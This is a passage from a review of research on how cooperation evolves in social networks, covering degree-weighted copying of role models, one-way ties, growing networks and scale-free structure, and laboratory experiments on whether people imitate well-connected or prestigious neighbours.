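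The group-biased rule also had the lowest threshold in all 24 real populations studied, which had between 31 and 510 members and included co-authors, political bodies and email contacts. Averaged over the five political populations, the threshold was 0.10 for the group-biased rule, 0.85 for the combined rule and 1.21 for the individual-biased rule. The copying was modelled, so these figures show what the rules would do in such populations, not that their members follow them.

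When players copied each other's rules as well as their strategies, cooperators tended to end up with the group-biased rule. Under this rule, the success of a cooperative group spreads cooperation even if no member is especially well connected or earns an especially high payoff. But if the whole population forms a single group, players have no other groups to compare with, so the rule amounts to copying a random member and gives cooperation no advantage.

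## What the model assumes about social ties

Degree-weighted choice needs only one fact about a network, the degrees of each player's neighbours. The simulations behind the results on cooperation assume much more about ties:

1. Ties are mutual. If A has a tie to B, each plays the other and each can copy the other.
2. Players learn only from the people they play with.
3. Nobody gains or loses a tie during the game.
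4. Every tie counts equally in play, and all players reconsider their strategies equally often.
5. Degrees vary as they do in a BA network.

Researchers have relaxed all five assumptions, but almost always in models where players do not prefer hubs as role models. We therefore have to work out separately what these results imply for degree-weighted choice.

### One-way ties

In these simulations a hub with 100 ties plays all 100 neighbours every round and can copy any of them. This may be realistic for a shopkeeper who knows every customer, but a celebrity does not know most of their followers and could not play them all or copy them.

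One-way ties are common. Su and Plotkin (2021), in *Evolution of cooperation with asymmetric social interactions*, cite a Costa Rican village where almost two-thirds of the visiting ties between families went in only one direction. In a 2009 sample of Twitter users, over 99% of follower relationships were one-way.

In the donation game, one player helps another at a cost c, and the other receives a benefit b. When the network has one-way ties, a tie from i to j means that i can help j but j cannot help i. Players may then copy either those who can help them or those whom they can help. If following a celebrity counts as helping them, then fans who copy the celebrity are copying someone they help.

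Su and Plotkin assume weak selection, so payoffs hardly affect who gets copied. A player with payoff π has a rate of 1 + δπ, where δ is tiny. A randomly chosen player copies the strategy of one of its available neighbours, with probability proportional to their rates. If δ is 0.01 and two neighbours earned 3 and 1, their rates are 1.03 and 1.01, and the player copies the one that earned 3 with probability 50.5%. The process is almost the same as the voter model, so researchers can solve that model first and add the effect of payoffs as a small correction.

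In this literature, selection "favours" cooperation if a single cooperator among defectors is more likely to take over than a single defector among cooperators. In a population of 100, this can be true when the cooperator's chance of taking over is barely above 1%, so it does not mean that most simulated players would end up cooperating.

If everybody has k mutual ties and the population is large, selection favours cooperation when b/c > k. Meng and colleagues explain this rule by comparing a cooperator and a defector who compete to be copied by the same player. Because strategies spread locally, the cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour. It therefore receives b more than the defector, but gives up c for each of its k neighbours.

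Su and Plotkin made the same comparison for networks where all ties are one-way and every player has k/2 in each direction. If players copy those who can help them, the competing cooperator has k/(2(k − 1)) more cooperating helpers than the defector, and loses c on each of its k/2 outgoing ties. Cooperation then requires b/c > k − 1. If players copy those whom they can help, cooperation requires b/c > k(k − 1)/(k − 2). With ten ties per player, the thresholds are 9 and 11.25, compared with 10 for mutual ties.

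A mixture works slightly better than either extreme. When k is large and a share p of the ties are one-way, the threshold is k(2 − p)²/(4 − 3p), which is lowest at p = 2/3. Even there it is only 11% below k. The effect was larger in four real networks, for which Su and Plotkin calculated the lowest b/c that favours cooperation:

| Network | One-way ties | All ties treated as mutual | Players copy those who can help them | Players copy those whom they can help |
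|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 families in Costa Rica | 45% | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.20 |
| 16 students in Australia | 54% | 21.49 | 19.82 | 15.86 |
| 95 physicians in Illinois | 80% | 10.41 | 8.32 | 5.07 |
| 1,726 Twitter users | 79% | 8.83 | 6.47 | 3.06 |

(The shares for the families and Twitter are lower than those above, probably because Su and Plotkin kept only the part of each network in which everybody can reach everybody else.)

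The threshold for cooperation fell most when players copied those they could help. A cooperator with many followers then benefits immediately, since each follower who copies it starts helping it. Cooperating hubs benefit from the same feedback when ties are mutual, but here the hub has to help only the few players it follows. Under this kind of copying, cooperation became easier when Su and Plotkin changed the directions of ties so that more of them pointed at the same players.

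The result for Twitter depends on treating a follow as a costly favour to the person followed. It might be more natural to say that a celebrity's posts benefit the followers. Help would then go from the person followed to the follower, and the figures in the table would not apply.

One-way ties also complicate degree-weighted choice, because a modeller would have to decide whether a neighbour's degree counts its followers, the people it follows, or both. The earlier formula for long-run weight relied on each tie having the same weight from both ends, but a one-way tie does not. *Evolutionary dynamics and fixation probabilities in directed networks* (2008) found that, with one-way ties, a strategy's chance of taking over depends on the structure of the whole network, not just on the degree of the player who starts with it.

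Suppose a celebrity has ten fans who look only to the celebrity. The celebrity looks only to an adviser, and the adviser looks only to one of the fans. The celebrity, the adviser and that fan then copy one another in a circle, so each has a long-run weight of 1/3. The adviser has one follower but as much lasting influence as the celebrity, who has ten. If all these ties were mutual and everybody chose uniformly among their ties, the celebrity would have a long-run weight of 11/24, or 0.46, and the adviser only 0.08.

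### Learning from people one does not play with

People often cooperate with one group and learn from another. An employee may share work with three colleagues but model their behaviour on a manager two departments away. Inaba and Akiyama (2022), in *Effect of expanding learning scope on the evolution of cooperation*, varied the ranges of interaction and learning separately on BA networks of 1,000 players with an average degree of 4.

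In each round, every player starts a public goods game with three others, drawn at random from within its playing range, which is a certain number of steps in the network. The enhancement factor is 2 or 3. Every player then draws three others from within its learning range and copies the one with the highest accumulated payoff, if that payoff is higher than its own. A range of one step covers only neighbours, two steps add the neighbours' neighbours, and five steps cover almost everyone. Players also pick a random strategy 1% of the time.

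With an enhancement factor of 3, a cooperator gets back 0.75 of each unit it contributes. When both ranges were one step, 88.6% of players cooperated. Cooperation fell to 28.8% when the learning range was widened to two steps, but rose again to 58.8% when it was widened to five. With a factor of 2, only 0.9% of players cooperated when both ranges were one step, and 16.8% did when the learning range was five.

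Widening the playing range was much worse for cooperation, which was about 0.5% for both factors at two or more steps. Random changes alone would produce this level, since half of the 1% who pick a random strategy cooperate. Inaba and Akiyama explain that cooperators around a cooperating hub are no longer protected, because defectors two steps away can exploit them.

To explain the dip and recovery, they simulated two neighbouring hubs, each with its own followers. At the start, one hub and its followers cooperated, while the other hub and its followers defected. When players could learn only from neighbours, followers copied their own hub. With a learning range of two steps, they could also copy the other hub. At a factor of 2, the longer range lowered cooperation on the side that began by cooperating from 100% to about 60%, and raised it among the followers on the defecting side from 0%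 to about 60%, so cooperation rose overall. At a factor of 2.5, cooperation ended almost 20 points lower on both sides.

In the full network, well-connected players cooperated slightly more than others when the learning range was one step, while low-degree players cooperated more when it was five. Inaba and Akiyama conclude that cooperation spreads through hubs at one step and through low-degree players at five, and that neither process works well at two. The dip in cooperation at two steps is clear in the data, but their two-star model is small compared with a network of 1,000, and it did not reproduce the recovery.

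The learning range also changes the effect of degree-weighted choice. Suppose players could pick anyone in a population of 5,000 with an average degree of 4. At α = 1, each would pick a hub with 100 ties with probability 100/20,000, the same as the chance that a newcomer attaches to it under preferential attachment. The hub would be the role model of 25 players a round on average, as it would if players chose uniformly among their neighbours. When players can pick anyone, a preference for hubs may therefore give hubs no more influence than they have when players copy random neighbours.

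Inaba and Akiyama did not give players a preference for hubs. In a later study, *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks through asymmetry between interaction and replacement* (2023), they note that earlier work found more cooperation when people play with and learn from the same partners as far as possible. They found some cases where using different ranges for playing and learning helped cooperation. Assuming that people play with and learn from the same partners can therefore bias results in either direction.

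### Ties that form during the game

The degree-weighted model keeps each player's degree fixed, but successful people often attract new contacts. Several models let newcomers attach to players with high payoffs, which is preferential attachment based on payoff instead of degree. This rule determines who gets new ties, but in all the models below players still choose role models uniformly among their neighbours.

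In Ren and colleagues' growing snowdrift network, a newcomer attaches to player i with probability proportional to M_i + W, where M_i is the player's accumulated payoff, averaged over 100 rounds, and W is a constant. If two players earn 20 and 2, the newcomer is ten times as likely to pick the first at W = 0 but only 2.8 times as likely at W = 8. Degrees came to follow a power law whose exponent depended on W but hardly at all on the game's r.

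No players cooperated while the network was small. Cooperation rose sharply as the network grew, then levelled off once there were about 2,000 players. It was higher at low W, where degrees were more unequal. However, Ren and colleagues gave everybody a new random strategy after each arrival, so no strategy could benefit from what had happened earlier. The rise therefore shows that the larger network supports cooperation better, not that growth itself does.

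In *Complex cooperative networks from evolutionary preferential attachment* (Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, 2008), strategies carry over as the network grows. Ten newcomers arrive between rounds of play until there are 1,000 players. Each newcomer takes either strategy with equal chance and forms two ties, attaching to player i with probability proportional to 1 − ε + ε·f_i, where f_i is player i's payoff in the one-parameter prisoner's dilemma. At ε = 0, newcomers attach at random. At ε = 0.99, a player who earned 10 is 991 times as likely to gain a tie as one who earned nothing.

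Hubs emerged only when ε was high, which is also when cooperation was highest. But as b increased, the hubs became mostly defectors, while cooperators were most common among players with intermediate degrees. On a fixed network, a defecting hub's payoff falls once its neighbours copy it. In a growing network, half of the newcomers start as cooperators, so the hub always has someone new to exploit, and its high payoff attracts more newcomers.

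When growth stopped, cooperation rose if b was below about 2.5, as cooperators took over the hubs. Above that value, cooperation died out. The usual feedback thus starts to work only after newcomers stop arriving.

A later version, in *Evolutionary game dynamics in a growing structured population* by Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2009), gave a different result. They used the donation game and the Fermi function, under which players sometimes copy a neighbour with a lower payoff. They measured cooperation when the network stopped growing, 10,000 rounds later, and after restarting the game on the finished network with random strategies. Cooperation fell after growth stopped, and the restarted game produced no significant cooperation, so in this model growth sustained cooperation rather than the finished network.

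A simple calculation shows how growth can help cooperators. Suppose three cooperators who have ties to one another receive ten newcomers, half of them defectors, before anyone plays:

- Each founder gains 6.7 ties on average and earns 5.3b − 8.7c in total.
- A defecting newcomer earns 2b from its two founders.

The founders are ahead if b/c exceeds 2.6, and this threshold is higher when fewer newcomers join per round. This reasoning is accurate only at the very start of growth.

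Poncela and colleagues attribute the difference between their two studies mainly to the Fermi function. The games also differ, since a cooperator who meets a defector loses nothing in the 2008 version but loses c in the 2009 version. Ichinose and Sayama found that this loss greatly reduces cooperation on BA networks.

None of these studies combined growth by payoff with degree-weighted choice. Combining them would create the rich-get-richer feedback that degree-weighted choice lacks on a fixed network, since a hub that neighbours copy could earn a higher payoff, gain ties and then be copied even more. This would help a cooperating hub. A defecting hub would gain fewer newcomers once its neighbours had copied it, but would keep its existing ties. If most hubs defect during growth, as in the 2008 study, a preference for hubs would probably spread defection faster until growth stops. Players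 in these models also can't cut their ties to defectors, which would be an obvious response.

### Unequal ties and unequal revision

Most people see some of their contacts far more often than others. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks*, gave each tie a weight of 1/(k_i·k_j), where k_i and k_j are the degrees of the two players, so ties between hubs are weak and ties between low-degree players are strong. A tie's weight affects both how much it counts in a player's averaged payoff and how likely the player is to copy the neighbour it connects them to.

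Under weak selection in the donation game, they found that selection favours cooperation when b/c exceeds approximately

(N − 2η) / (N·R − 2η)

provided the denominator is positive. N is the number of players, and R is the chance that a random walker who takes two steps along the ties, with stronger ties more likely, ends up where it started. The term η measures inequality. It is ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩², with each player's degree replaced by the total weight of its ties.

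If all ties have equal weight, R is 1/⟨k⟩. With 100 players and an average of four ties, the threshold is 4.26 when everyone has four ties and 4.60 on a network with hubs, where η is 2.07. Hubs therefore make cooperation harder in this setting, the opposite of what Santos and Pacheco found. But in a population of 5,000, the same formula gives a threshold of about 4.0 for both networks, so the disadvantage of hubs under weak selection seems to be largely limited to small populations.

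The weights lower the threshold mainly by raising R. With equal weights, a walker who moves to a neighbour with two ties returns half the time, while one who moves to a hub with 20 ties returns one time in 20. Weakening the ties to hubs sends the walker to low-degree neighbours more often. In the 34-member karate club network, the threshold fell from 7.35 to 3.68. It also fell in all 13 real networks that Wang and colleagues tested. Among nearly 30,000 artificial networks, the share in which some b/c favours cooperation rose from 79% to 87%.

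The tie weights in the 2025 model are closely related to degree-weighted choice, which is equivalent to giving every tie the weight (k_i·k_j)^α. If payoffs didn't matter, players in the 2025 model would copy their neighbours with exactly the probabilities that degree-weighted choice gives for α = −1. The 2025 result therefore fits Ren and colleagues' finding that negative α raised cooperation when payoffs were averaged. It doesn't directly confirm that finding, because low-degree neighbours in the 2025 model also count for more in a player's payoff.

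An earlier study of unequal ties, *Enhancement of cooperation by giving high-degree neighbors more help*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Its cooperators share out their help in proportion to k^α, and cooperation peaked at α of around 0.6. Players compared total payoffs, so the extra help gave hubs high payoffs and they became stable cooperators. At α = 4 all the hubs still cooperated, but their low-degree neighbours received so little help that most of them defected. Whether it is better to strengthen or weaken ties to hubs seems to depend on whether hubs benefit from their total payoffs.

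Players may also differ in how often they reconsider their strategies, and Meng and colleagues' comparison of neighbours helps explain why hubs that revise slowly favour cooperation. If players revise at a rate of 1/k, where k is their number of neighbours, a cooperator competing with a defector has on average more than one extra cooperating neighbour, instead of exactly one, and the threshold for cooperation can fall below the average degree. If well-connected players revise more often, the advantage is less than one neighbour and the threshold rises. A computer search for the best revision rates also assigned low rates to hubs.

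If payoffs don't matter, the voter model's argument implies that a player who revises at a rate of 1/k has a long-run weight proportional to k². This matches the estimate for degree-weighted choice at α = 1, although here hubs gain influence by changing strategy less often rather than by being role models more often. Slow revision doesn't always help, since Szolnoki and Szabó found that making randomly chosen players on a lattice learn slowly hardly changed cooperation. It probably matters that the slow players in Meng and colleagues' model have many neighbours to convert.

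In *Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation*, Wang (2026) let players differ in how they use information. Player i looks at s_i randomly chosen neighbours and gives its own strategy a weight of θ_i. If payoffs are almost equal, it keeps its strategy with probability θ_i, so a hub with θ = 0.8 copies a neighbour in only a fifth of its revisions. A high θ therefore makes hubs change strategy less often, as a low revision rate does.

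Holding the average amount of information constant, Wang found that cooperation was easiest on networks with hubs when the hubs looked at more neighbours and gave their own strategies more weight. Raising this weight, θ, from a low level at first made cooperation harder, and it helped only once θ was high. On networks where everybody has the same degree, the distribution of θ made no difference. Wang also let newcomers attach preferentially to players with a high θ, which helped cooperation, but this rule again concerns who gains ties.

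Wang then looked for the same pattern on GitHub, a site where programmers share and contribute to software. The data covered 464,853 developers with about two million ties from the preceding week, and their behaviour on 12 February 2025. The hubs were the 5% with the most ties. Wang measured a hub's θ by how consistently it behaved across projects with different owners and how often it rejected contributions from outsiders. A developer cooperated by working on other people's projects. The average cooperation among a hub's neighbours was:

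| | Low θ | High θ |
|---|---|---|
| Hub looked at no neighbour's work that day | 0.327 | 0.375 |
| Hub looked at some neighbours' work | 0.444 | 0.544 |

When Wang compared hubs within the same group of projects and controlled for degree and recent activity, only θ remained a reliable predictor. This suggests that people copied the hubs, but does not show it. Strict maintainers may simply run well-organised projects that attract active contributors. Rejecting outsiders' work is also an indirect measure of how firmly somebody holds to a strategy.

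### Why the weak-selection results do not carry over directly

In the models of Su and Plotkin, Meng and colleagues, and Wang, Yi and colleagues, a player revising its strategy ignores its own payoff and chooses among its neighbours partly by their payoffs. Under degree-weighted choice, the player picks one neighbour without looking at payoffs and then compares that neighbour's payoff with its own, which is a crucial difference under weak selection.

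Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information*, analysed both kinds of copying for N players with d neighbours each. If players ignore their own payoffs and compare at least two neighbours, selection favours cooperation only when b/c exceeds a threshold of d(N − 2)/(N − 2d), which is 6.7 for 100 players with six neighbours. If they compare themselves with a single neighbour, the threshold is 1 − N, or −99. A negative threshold means that selection does not favour cooperation, however large the benefit.

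The earlier argument about neighbours explains this. A cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour than a defector, not counting the player who is revising. But when a neighbouring cooperator and defector compare themselves directly, the defector also receives b from the cooperator, which cancels the cooperator's advantage and leaves it with its costs.

This result applies to averaged payoffs and mostly to networks where every player has the same degree. It can change when payoffs are accumulated and the network has hubs. Mittal, Pinheiro and Vasconcelos (2025), in *Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior*, simulated players who used the Fermi function to compare their accumulated payoff with that of one random neighbour. Selection could favour cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma if players rarely changed strategy for outside reasons and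 degrees were unequal enough.

When such outside changes were frequent, it could not. Mittal and colleagues showed that, for T > S, cooperation then requires

(R − P)/(T − S) > (κ + 1)/(κ − 1)

where κ is the average of two numbers, the mean degree and the mean degree of players' neighbours. If everybody has four neighbours, the right-hand side is 1.67. For a BA network of 5,000 players with the same average degree, it is about 1.38, if neighbours' degrees are unrelated. Hubs lower the bar, but in a prisoner's dilemma the left-hand side is always below 1, so cooperation can't clear it.

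The strength of selection also matters. In the simulations of degree-weighted choice, whether a player copies its role model often depends almost entirely on payoffs. A large α harms cooperation in these simulations partly because other hubs copy a defecting hub while its payoff is still high. Under weak selection, a high payoff gives that hub almost no advantage, so this problem hardly exists. A modeller can therefore take from these studies the idea that steady hubs help cooperation, but not the numerical thresholds.

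### How many social networks look like BA networks

All three founding simulations of degree-weighted choice used BA networks, whose degrees follow a power law. Researchers often call such networks "scale-free". In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2019) tested how common they are, using 928 network data sets from biology, technology, transport, information systems and social life. They fitted a power law to the high-degree end of each degree distribution, checked whether it was statistically plausible, and compared it with other distributions.

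Only 4% of the datasets met the strictest criteria for scale-free structure, and 49% showed no evidence of it even by the weakest. A log-normal distribution, which also allows very high degrees but is not a power law, fitted better than the power law in 48% of cases, equally well in 40%, and worse in 12%. Social networks were at best weakly scale-free.

The strictest categories are hard to meet because they require an exponent between 2 and 3. The BA model's exponent is exactly 3, so even a network grown by Barabási and Albert's own rule could fail if its estimated exponent were slightly above 3. However, this objection does not affect the comparison with the log-normal distribution, which is the more damaging result.

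Critics also objected to the definition of "scale-free". Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, summarises the most common argument, that a network is scale-free if its degrees would approach a power law as it kept growing by the same mechanism. A finite network could then fail a statistical test and still be scale-free. Holme points out that testing this would require inferring how the network grows and extrapolating to infinite size, which is impossible if nobody recorded its growth.

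Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, used a looser definition of scale-free, in which the degree distribution may deviate from a pure power law as long as its tail has the same exponent. They estimated that scale-free networks are not nearly as rare under this definition. *Scale-Free Networks beyond Power-Law Degree Distribution* (2023) proposes using "degree–degree distance", a property of each tie rather than each player. In real networks, this distance appears to follow a power law more closely than degree does. But the paper proves that a network can have a power law for degree–degree distance without having one for degree, so the closer fit is little help to models that rely on the degrees themselves.

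The exact degree distribution probably matters less for degree-weighted choice than this dispute suggests, because the rule depends on the ratios between neighbours' degrees. If 5,000 players had log-normal degrees with the same average (4) and the same ⟨k²⟩ (34) as in the BA network, about 55 of them would have at least 20 ties, compared with about 50 in the BA network. The largest hub, however, would have roughly 60 ties instead of 140. Most players would have a similar mixture of neighbours, but results that depend on one or two very large hubs could change.

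Holme writes that most researchers already cared more about whether a distribution has a heavy tail than about whether it is a power law. That standard makes sense here too, since the rule only requires degrees to vary widely.

Who is connected to whom may be a more serious problem, since the best α probably depends on how many ties hubs have to one another. In their study of growing networks, Ren and colleagues note that well-connected people tend to have ties to one another in almost all social networks, but that this tendency is negligible in BA networks. It appeared in their own model as W increased.

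## Do people copy the well connected?

Degree-weighted choice assumes that people change strategy by picking a neighbour and comparing payoffs, and that they pick well-connected neighbours more often. Experimenters have tested the first assumption by paying volunteers to play a prisoner's dilemma on a network. Evidence on the second comes mostly from research on whom people learn skills and knowledge from.

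### Imitation in the laboratory

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, studied 400 biology students in Germany. They put each group of 16 on a 4 × 4 grid with joined edges, so everybody had four neighbours. A player earned 0.30 euros from each neighbour when both cooperated and 0.10 when both defected. A defector earned 0.40 from a cooperator, who earned nothing. In fifteen groups, players kept the same neighbours for all 25 rounds. In the other ten, they moved everybody to a random position after each round, which stops cooperators from forming lasting clusters.

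Keeping the same neighbours made no significant difference. About 70% of players cooperated at first in both treatments, and cooperation then declined in both.

Traulsen and colleagues checked the 5,760 choices in the fixed groups against the rule that players copy the highest earner among themselves and their neighbours. Early in the game, 62% of choices fitted this rule, rising to about 85% in the last round according to their fitted trend. But most players were defecting by then, so a player who kept defecting often counted as a match.

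Players also switched when they had nobody to copy. Defectors with four defecting neighbours cooperated in the next round 25% of the time, and cooperators with four cooperating neighbours defected 28% of the time, although the second case occurred only 45 times. In the simulations described so far, players change strategy at random in at most 1% of rounds, and in many of the simulations they never do.

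For the largest of these experiments, reported in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) recruited 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 from 42 Spanish schools. They placed 625 of them on a square grid and 604 on a network where players had between 2 and 16 neighbours. A player earned 7 units from mutual cooperation, 10 from defecting against a cooperator and nothing otherwise, which corresponds to b = 1.43. The game lasted 51 rounds.

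Cooperation followed nearly the same path on both networks, falling from about 60% to 40% within a few rounds and then more slowly to about 30%. On the network with unequal degrees, players with many neighbours cooperated about as often as the others, but there were too few of them for a precise estimate. By the estimate used earlier, a BA network of the same size would have a hub with about 49 ties, three times as many as the best-connected student had.

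The prediction that hubs promote cooperation depends on accumulated payoffs, but the students saw their neighbours' payoffs averaged per tie, so this result may not contradict it. When Szolnoki and colleagues simulated averaged payoffs on a BA network, cooperators practically disappeared once b exceeded 1.2. A model of imitation with averaged payoffs would therefore also predict little benefit from hubs at b = 1.43. The students' choices did not depend on the payoff differences they saw, which is better evidence against imitation.

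Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2014), in *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, combined the grid data from both studies with data from an experiment in Madrid, in which 169 people each played eight neighbours for 47 rounds. Between 63% and 76% of choices matched that of the best-paid player in the neighbourhood. To remove any influence from neighbours while keeping each person's behaviour, the researchers then moved every player's whole sequence of choices to a random place on the grid, and repeated this 1,000 times. The number of matches was similar, so most of the original matches were probably due to chance.

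A Fermi function fitted the German data well, but this does not show that players compared payoffs, because payoff differences also depend on how many neighbours cooperated. When Grujić and colleagues compared only situations with the same number of cooperating neighbours, the payoff difference no longer predicted who switched. Their simulated players, who responded to their neighbours' actions and ignored payoffs, produced a similar curve.

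*Do people imitate when making decisions?* (Grujić and Lenaerts, 2020) tested imitation by hiding neighbours' earnings, which players need to see to imitate higher earners. In the experiment, 144 participants played 50 rounds on 4 × 4 grids. Eighty saw their neighbours' actions and earnings, and 64 saw only the actions. Cooperation fell from about 50% to between 30% and 40% in both treatments, but players switched for different reasons. According to the fitted model, a player who earned the same as their neighbours switched 29% of the time in either treatment. If the neighbours earned 10 points more than the player, the player switched 35% of the time when earnings were hidden and 44% when they were visible. For comparison, a player earned 20 points in a round when everybody cooperated.

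Seeing earnings therefore had some effect, which fits imitation, but Grujić and Lenaerts acknowledge that the effect might also be an emotional reaction to being worse off. Their analysis treats all 7,200 choices as independent, although they came from 144 people in nine groups, so the statistical evidence is probably weaker than reported.

People also show little interest in their neighbours' earnings when they have to pay to see them. Kovářík, Mengel and Romero (2017), in *Learning in Network Games*, had 442 students play 20 rounds, mostly in networks of eight. In many groups, players had to buy information before choosing. Each item about past play cost 1 unit, and players typically earned 25 to 35 units a round. They asked for their neighbours' past actions 40% to 50% of the time, but for their neighbours' payoffs only 8% to 12%.

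Kovářík and colleagues found almost no imitation. Most players either repeated what had earned them the most or chose the best reply to their neighbours' last actions. Players with several neighbours tended to rely on their own past earnings, so well-connected players may be the least likely to copy anybody. In the main game, neighbours generally earned more when they chose different actions, so copying a neighbour would often have been a mistake. But most players followed the same two rules in a game that rewarded matching one's neighbours.

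### Conditional cooperation

The rule that best fits the grid experiments depends on what players and their neighbours did in the previous round, not on payoffs. In all three experiments that Grujić and colleagues compared, players who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again when more of their neighbours had also cooperated. Players who had just defected responded weakly, and some cooperated slightly less when more of their neighbours had cooperated, perhaps to exploit them. The researchers call this pattern "moody conditional cooperation".

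If people are conditional cooperators, a cooperating hub loses the advantage it has in simulations with accumulated payoffs. In those simulations, each neighbour who copies the hub raises its payoff, which makes the other neighbours more likely to copy it. Conditional cooperators count the hub as one cooperating neighbour among several, however much it earns. Likewise, a defecting hub doesn't lose influence over them when its payoff collapses.

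The data from Grujić and Lenaerts give an idea of how small the effect of one neighbour is. In their treatment with visible payoffs, a linear fit gives the chance that a player cooperates as roughly

0.18 + 0.35 (if it cooperated in the last round) + 0.11 × (share of neighbours who cooperated)

When one of four neighbours switches to cooperation, the player's chance of cooperating therefore rises by less than three percentage points. By contrast, the player in the earlier Fermi function example switched to the hub's strategy in 63% of rounds at α = 1.

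The same equation shows why the network doesn't affect average cooperation. If everybody cooperates with probability x, the expected share of cooperating neighbours is also x, whether a player has two neighbours or 100. Cooperation then settles where x = 0.18 + 0.35x + 0.11x, which gives x = 0.33, close to what the experiment found. If people weighted their neighbours by degree, the weights would still add up to 1, so the equation would not change. Under this rule, α has no effect on average cooperation.

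Degree weighting could still affect how much a hub influences its neighbours. Suppose a player's neighbours have 20, 4, 2 and 2 ties. If the best-connected neighbour always cooperates instead of always defecting, and the others behave as before, the player's long-run chance of cooperating rises by about 4 percentage points when all neighbours count equally, and by about 12 points with degree weights at α = 1. Both effects are modest, and no experiment has tested whether conditional cooperators weight their neighbours by degree.

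*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) similarly predicted that populations of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators would cooperate as much on very different networks as in a well-mixed population. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' experiment with 1,229 students agreed with this prediction.

Other rules could also produce the observed pattern. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) describes the Spanish data as a mixture of selfishness and conformity to what neighbours do. *Interdependence between individual and social learning shapes cooperation with asymmetric exploration* (Hou, She and colleagues, 2025) models players who sometimes imitate neighbours and sometimes try the opposite strategy for a while, keeping it if it gives a higher payoff. Simulated players who do both also behave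 like moody conditional cooperators. This makes the experiments weaker evidence against imitation in general, although the model reproduces only the general shape of human behaviour, not the numerical results of any particular experiment.

### What laboratory networks leave out

A defender of degree-weighted choice can reply that these experiments gave players no reason to prefer hubs. Players were anonymous, and in Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' experiment they saw only their neighbours' actions and payoffs per tie, so they had little to distinguish a neighbour with 16 ties from one with two. Ren and colleagues justify the rule by status, which the experiments hid. The results are therefore much stronger evidence against the model's adoption step than against its rule for choosing role models.

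The experiments were also short, so they might have missed a slow rise in cooperation. The longest had only a few dozen rounds, while in Szolnoki and colleagues' simulation with accumulated payoffs, the last defecting hub started cooperating after about 16,000. *The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010) limits the conclusion from the German results to time spans that experiments can reach. But the short duration doesn't explain why players paid so little attention to payoffs, since a rule for copying neighbours should be visible from the first rounds.

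Hou and colleagues contrast the German results with an experiment by Rand and colleagues, in which static networks helped people cooperate when the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeded the number of neighbours. Grujić and Lenaerts chose payoffs that met the same condition, with a ratio of 5 and four neighbours, and expected 45% to 60% of players to cooperate, but only 30% to 40% did. The disagreement remains unresolved, but both experiments used networks where everybody has the same degree, so neither shows whether people follow hubs.

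### Whom people choose to learn from

In 2001, the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White proposed an account of prestige that is close to Ren and colleagues' idea of status. In their account, learners give skilled people respect and attention in exchange for the chance to learn from them, and others can then use that respect as a clue to who is skilled. The clue is useful because a single success may be luck and, as *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* explains, people who don't yet have a skill can find it hard to recognise in others.

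In the prestige account, people look to those whom many others already look to, which resembles a preference for hubs. However, prestige depends on how much attention someone receives, whereas degree in the model counts mutual ties. Prestige also creates feedback that degree-weighted choice lacks, because each new learner makes the person more visible.

Some people have many ties without having prestige. A landlord may deal with 50 tenants, none of whom wants to learn from the landlord. *The Big Man Mechanism*, a review of this research, describes a study of university sports teams in which prestige and dominance formed separate, uncorrelated hierarchies. The leaders in Ren and colleagues' example, who deal with many people, can be prestigious or dominant, but Henrich and Gil-White's theory predicts that people willingly imitate only the prestigious ones.

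Henrich and Broesch tested the theory in Fijian villages in 2011. According to the summary in *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics*, villagers were more likely to learn from people they saw as successful or knowledgeable, even when that success was in a different area. The networks of who learned from whom were centralised, so villagers largely agreed on who was worth learning from.

This shows that influence is unequal in a real community, but it provides little evidence about α, since a person is at the centre of a learning network because many people learn from them. To find out whether people prefer to learn from the well connected, a researcher would have to measure ties separately, for example by recording who works or eats with whom, and then test whether those ties predict who is chosen as a teacher.

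Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020), in *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, studied how prestige emerged in an online general-knowledge quiz where participants could copy one another's answers. A participant's prestige was the number of times others had copied them. People used this number to decide whom to copy when it was an indirect sign of success and they could not see scores. When they could see scores, they preferred those.

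That preference fits poorly with the model, in which players use payoffs only in the adoption step. The quiz suggests that people who can see payoffs would also use them to decide whom to consult, as in the models by Shi and colleagues and by Qiang and colleagues, and degree would then matter little. Degree is more likely to matter where people can see who is popular but not who is doing well. But then they could not compare payoffs to decide whether to copy, as players in the model do.

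People also care about what somebody is known for. In a later study, *Trusting the experts* (Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan, 2021), participants strongly preferred to copy people with prestige in the topic of the question over people with general prestige. They preferred general prestige to prestige in a different topic, and prestige in a different topic to none. A well-connected person may therefore be copied in matters outside their expertise, but less than an expert in those matters would be.

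Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that reputation itself affects whom people copy. *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* analysed programming contests in which entrants could build on one another's code. Entrants copied past leaders more than they copied non-leaders, even when the leaders' current entries had not taken first place. This held after the analysis controlled for each entry's quality, and it carried over to later contests.

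People benefit from copying a good quiz answer or a good program, but they usually lose money by copying a cooperator in a prisoner's dilemma, so a preference for prestigious teachers may not extend to cooperation. *Cooperation and status in organizations* (Eckel, Fatas and Wilson, 2010) comes closest to testing this. Groups of four played a public goods game on a star network, in which one central player observed the other three and they observed that player. The central player was either the person with the highest score on a trivia quiz or the one with the lowest.

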